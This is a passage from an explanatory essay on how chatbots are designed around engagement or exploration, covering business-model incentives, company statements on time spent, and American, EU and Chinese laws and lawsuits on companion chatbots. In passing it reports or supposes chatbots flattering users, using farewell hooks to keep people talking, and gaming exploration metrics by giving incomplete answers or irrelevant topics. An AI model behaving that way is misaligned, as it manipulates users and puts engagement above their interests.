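Someone checking a train time just wants the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that an answer on the results page can satisfy a person who clicks on nothing. *The Rise of AI Search* describes two randomised experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people needed for a task, with similar accuracy when the model was right. Adding exploration to these tasks would take away much of the benefit.

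How much time exploration takes from users who don't want it depends on how the product offers it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and 800 of them want only the answer. If an exploratory screen delays each of the 800 by 15 seconds, they lose 200 minutes in total, and the other 200 people must each gain something worth more than a minute to make up for it. If the chatbot answers first and adds one line that takes two seconds to ignore, those 200 people each need a gain worth only eight seconds.

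A chatbot should usually give the answer first, unless the person wants to learn. Bastani and colleagues found that students given answers on request did worse in their exam. The chatbot can ask which kind of help someone wants or infer it from their wording, though classifiers for recognising exploration make many mistakes.

### Exploration can be a hook too

A company could defend features that keep people scrolling by saying they encourage exploration. At The Washington Post, AI answers led to more searches and increased time on the site by 13%. Red-Rec raises a harder problem, because a tool that refreshes a dull feed removes a reason to stop. Boredom can be a useful signal that someone has had enough, and six of the 12 people Xie and Qi interviewed switched to another app when their feed became dull.

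Supporters can reply that the same feature helps a person who wants a new hobby, and that boredom doesn't always lead people to do something better. Both replies are fair, but minutes of use can't show which effect is larger. The company would have to compare what people do with and without the tool, including after they close the app. If it adds an exploratory feature but keeps only the versions that lengthen sessions, it is still optimising for engagement.

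### Who decides which curiosity is worthwhile?

Another objection is that designers would impose their own tastes. Mishra and Henriksen prefer open-ended discovery to seeking quick answers, and many teachers would agree. But a user may find celebrity gossip more interesting than the causes of the First World War, and it isn't obvious that a software company should try to change this. Designers would also have to choose which opposing views to include in an answer about taxation, and adding opposing views to an answer about whether the Earth is round would mislead people.

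Every product favours some interests over others. A feed that ranks posts by expected minutes does so without asking users whether they approve. The best solution is to let users decide, for example by telling the chatbot whether they want to understand a subject, finish a task or pass the time. They could change their answer at any time. Xie and Qi's interviewees wanted more suggestions when browsing idly and fewer when comparing products to buy, which suggests that one setting won't suit the same person all day.

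Letting users choose their settings doesn't remove the designer's influence, because many people never change a default. Designers therefore have reason to choose defaults that interfere little, such as a direct answer with visible sources, and to leave stronger features, such as provocations, to people who ask for them.

### A new target can be gamed as well

Designing for exploration requires a way to measure it, and each obvious measure is easy to raise without helping users. A chatbot could increase the number of topics by mentioning irrelevant ones, the number of follow-up questions by giving incomplete answers, and the number of sources opened by omitting an important fact. At The Washington Post, the effective number of topics rose partly because the AI displayed more topics.

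Yu and colleagues' method is harder to game, since it asks people to write down arguments before and after their research. But a chatbot that ended every conversation with a numbered list of arguments would still help people score well a minute later, whether or not they understood any of them. Asking a week later, without the chatbot, would be a better test. For Priya, the test could include a situation the chatbot hadn't mentioned, such as what to do if she misses a dose.

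Once a company measures what a user knows, it no longer needs to count how much she explored. This is a good reason to treat exploration as a design approach and judge it by its results. In tests of those results, exploration will do better when it helps people understand a subject or make a better choice, and a short answer will do better when that is all they need.

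## What do business models and laws push companies to optimise?

A company that knows how to measure what its users learn may still choose to maximise something else. What it maximises depends partly on how it earns money, because an extra hour of use costs the company money under some business models and earns it money under others. It also depends on the law, and several governments have begun to restrict features that keep people talking.

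### What 100 extra messages are worth

Suppose a chatbot's closing questions lead Tom to send 100 extra messages in a month, and each costs the company 0.2 cents to answer. With a subscription, Tom pays a flat $20 a month. With advertising, the company shows him one ad for every five messages and earns $15 per thousand views. With usage pricing, he pays 1 cent per message.

| Business model | Extra income | Extra cost | Extra profit |
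|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $0 | $0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Advertising | $0.30 | $0.20 | +$0.10 |
| Usage pricing | $1.00 | $0.20 | +$0.80 |

Most of these figures are invented, but a sales document leaked in March 2026 listed $15 as the lowest price for ChatGPT ads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

Each message costs a subscription company money and brings in no revenue directly. In any one month, the most profitable customer is someone who pays and never opens the app, but that customer will probably cancel. Extra messages pay for themselves if they build a habit that makes a subscriber even slightly more likely to renew. Raising the chance of another $20 payment by one percentage point is worth 20 cents, ignoring the cost of serving the subscriber next month. The company therefore has much more reason to want frequent visits than long ones.

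Extra messages increase advertising profit only while the ad views earn more than the replies cost. In this example, the break-even price is $10 per thousand views. The messages make a profit of 10 cents at the $15 price in the leaked document, and would have made $1.00 at ChatGPT's launch price of $60.

Advertisers can also pay by the click, as OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains. If people click on one advertisement in 200 and each click earns $3, Tom's 20 extra views still bring in 30 cents on average. But the company now earns more when he talks about buying saucepans than when he talks about how he slept.

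Extra messages, including any that Tom sends because an earlier answer was wrong, are most profitable under usage pricing. But usage pricing also gives the customer a bill to compare with the results. The software company that He and colleagues studied could see that its spending on Claude Code had risen twentyfold while its output had less than doubled.

The company earns no more under any of these models if Priya can still explain her condition a month later. Her 20 messages would bring in 6 cents from advertising, or 20 cents from usage pricing, whether the explanation was right or wrong.

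OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, subscriptions, products for businesses and usage-based charges for developers as sources of income. Fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users subscribe, so advertising lets the company earn money from the rest.

### OpenAI's statements about time spent

Before OpenAI sold advertising, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about minutes or clicks, but it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

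Short, frequent visits suit a subscription business, because long visits cost the company money and return visits make renewals more likely. OpenAI itself wrote that people whom ChatGPT helps will choose to subscribe "for the long haul".

OpenAI's conduct fits both parts of its August statement. It later cut back ChatGPT's unnecessary follow-up questions, but it had also released the flattering GPT-4o update after good results on users returning daily, and then set a goal of more daily users. OpenAI did not explain in the statement how it measures whether people have done what they came to do.

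OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", The Next Web reports. In January 2026 the company announced advertisements and a set of principles, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The blogger Reece (2026), who quotes the principles, doubted that a company making money from advertisements could resist wanting more of them.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly, reaching annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, it operated in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

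Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is less than $1 for each of the more than a billion weekly users. One $20 subscription payment therefore brought in as much as a year of advertising to more than 20 average users, so the pressure to sell more ad views may still have been modest in August. Users who see advertisements bring in more than this average, because it also counts subscribers to the more expensive plans, who don't see them, and users in the many countries that had none for much of the year.

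People on the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept a smaller daily allowance, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Free users who keep the advertisements can therefore use ChatGPT more each day than those who turn them off.

OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still try to increase how often people visit, which would also give it more views to sell. The promise would be easier to check if the company published the measures it can use to decide A/B tests.

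### Anthropic's case against advertisements

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic says it rejects advertising in Claude partly because even ads kept apart from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It points out that the most useful conversation "might be a short one".

Without advertising, Anthropic has less reason to prolong conversations. But it relies on subscriptions and business contracts, so it still gains when people form a habit and renew. It also charges developers by usage, so it earns more when Claude does more work. The company doesn't explain in the post which measures it uses to choose between versions of Claude. It says it might reconsider advertising, and promises to be transparent about its reasons if it does.

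The argument describes incentives accurately, and it also serves the interests of a company that sells mainly to businesses and developers. Finding out whether Claude is better at letting users end a conversation would require a test, such as saying goodbye to several assistants and comparing their replies.

### Microsoft's plan for Scout

In June 2026 Microsoft announced Scout, an always-on agent for Microsoft 365 that its employees had been testing since March under the name ClawPilot. On the same day, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal plan to take the product from "addictive app to agentic platform" in three phases, the first of which was "Make people addicted".

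According to the plan, this phase meant adding users and building skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily", and this was already happening.

Two days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal". He wrote that he didn't know what the document was or who was "writing and leaking this nonsense", and suggested that whoever was doing so might want to work elsewhere. The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan* reports that his message went to about 50 top engineers. A spokesperson said Microsoft wanted to give people more time back, not more screen time.

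404 Media replied in *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* that its original article had already named the authors. The document listed two Microsoft executives, Omar Shahine, who leads Scout, and Jakob Werner. It included a note that they had written it with AI and that a human had "verified every sentence". 404 Media says it asked Microsoft about the phrase before publishing and received only a link to the Scout announcement.

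The document is good evidence of what the Scout team planned, but not of what Microsoft then built. "Addicted" may have been a careless word for "loyal", and neither the plan nor Nadella's message identifies the metrics used to judge the team's success. Because Scout works in the background, Microsoft could reduce users' screen time, as its spokesperson promised, and still achieve the daily dependence described in the plan.

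### American laws on companion chatbots

Several American states introduced or passed chatbot bills in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California and New York have since gone further. The rules in the table protect people under 18.

| Law | Main rules on engagement | In force | Financial penalties or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
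| California, SB 243 | A break reminder every three hours | 1 January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | Limits of one hour a session and two hours a day; no push notifications; measures against discouraging breaks | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one |
| New York, S. 9051-B | No flattery; no engagement optimisation that overrides safety guardrails | 1 January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |

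The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) requires the reminder only when the company knows that the user is a minor. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a much stronger draft, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final law omits this requirement. It would have been difficult to apply, because Priya's chatbot encourages her to continue when it offers to tell her which painkillers to avoid, just as Tom's does when it asks whether he cooks often.

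Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Under the law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), only a parent can change the time limits, turn on notifications or let the chatbot use earlier conversations in later ones. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return often, claiming a special understanding of the child or giving excessive praise.

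According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to some general assistants as well as companion apps. Companies that don't determine users' ages must give every user the protections meant for children. The old reminder rule appears to end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin, so California law may not require any break reminders during those six months.

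A prosecutor could prove a breach of the time limits from a company's logs. The law doesn't define a continuous session, so a child who closes the app for two minutes might be able to start another hour, though the daily limit would still apply. That limit applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours with each of three companies' chatbots without any company breaking the law.

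A prosecutor could try to show that a chatbot discourages breaks by copying the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, using an account registered to a child to say goodbye to the chatbot hundreds of times. A reply such as "You're leaving already?" would look like a breach. A promise of one more thing would be less clear, although it kept people chatting longest in the experiment. Even a clear breach in one conversation might not be enough, because the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results.

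Companies must also pay for independent audits, the first by 2029 for existing products. Those with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including many makers of companion apps, are exempt from this requirement until 2032 but still face the financial penalties. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million.

Time limits are simple to enforce, but they use time as a proxy for harm. A 17-year-old who spends two hours revising physics with a chatbot reaches the same limit as one who spends two hours with a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend. Parents can raise the limit only if they link their account to the child's.

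A New York law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits a chatbot from generating "outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede" its safety guardrails. Training a chatbot to prolong conversations would not seem to break this rule unless doing so overrides a guardrail, so the rule restricts a company less if its guardrails are weak. To prove a breach, the state's attorney general would probably need internal evidence, such as the scores used in training or A/B test results.

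The ban on flattery is broader and easier to investigate. The attorney general's staff could give a chatbot the kind of conflict Cheng and colleagues used and see whether it sided with a user who was in the wrong. A company can offer flattery to adults only after checking their age by an approved method.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Encouragement from a tutor is one unclear case, since a student may need some praise to keep working.

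California's separate law on social media requires platforms to stop offering features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to users under 16, or to keep those users off altogether. Compliance is easier to check than it would be for a chatbot, because an inspector can see whether a video plays automatically but would have to read a chatbot's replies to find those that encourage users to keep talking.

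### Do break reminders work?

OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The pop-up asks whether it is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button suits someone who wants to stop because the conversation hasn't helped. OpenAI gave no evidence in its announcement that the reminders shorten sessions or leave people better off.

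The closest evidence is from Allcott and colleagues, who tested social media limits that cut use by 16%. But those users chose their own limits and usually couldn't override them on the same day, while a chatbot user can dismiss a reminder with one tap. The result therefore supports letting people set firm limits for themselves more than it supports pop-ups. It is also weak evidence about teenagers, because the participants were adults.

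Most people would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Ben, the heaviest of the five invented users, averaged 34 minutes a session. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, every participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The people who would see the reminder, those in extremely long conversations, may benefit most from stopping, but they may also be the least likely to take the advice.

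A company could test reminders by randomly assigning adults to see one after 30 minutes, after an hour or not at all. It would need to track use for the rest of the day as well as session length. If a reminder ended one session in ten 20 minutes early, it would save an average of two minutes per session, but only one minute if half of those who stopped came back later for the full 20. The company should also ask people a week later whether they were glad they stopped, since a reminder could interrupt someone just before they ask their most important question.

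### European and Chinese rules

The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. As of the next day, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

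The Digital Fairness Act would let people turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fines for breaches affecting several countries could reach 6% of a company's global turnover, The Brussels Times reports in *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU, including the value of lost time. This estimate covers the whole proposal, which also addresses areas such as subscriptions and misleading prices. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights but argues that it leaves too much work to users. For example, a regulator can easily check that the off switch exists and works, but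 each user still has to find and use it.

It is also unclear how well the proposal would work for AI. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find that it makes significant advances but think parts of the text need clarifying or improving. They leave open whether it would protect people well when they use AI agents. An autoplay switch turns off one feature, whereas a chatbot's warmth or habit of asking questions affects every reply.

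The EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. To apply this ban to farewell hooks, a regulator would have to prove the harm as well as the manipulation. Months of lost sleep might be enough harm, but the 82 extra seconds that Jessie's most effective hook gained would not be.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that prohibited companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The draft also required companies to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. Unless a company had documented a prohibited goal, a regulator would have to infer it from what the company measures and rewards. Meta's description of how it trained its characters to increase engagement provides useful evidence of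 this kind, but few companies publish anything like it.

### Court cases

American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot's maker is liable for its design. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She did not decide whether the app was defective or addictive, and no jury did either, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

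Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If the case goes far enough, the states can demand internal documents. Those could show how each feature changed people's use of ChatGPT in A/B tests, and what else OpenAI knew about the feature's effects when it decided to keep it.
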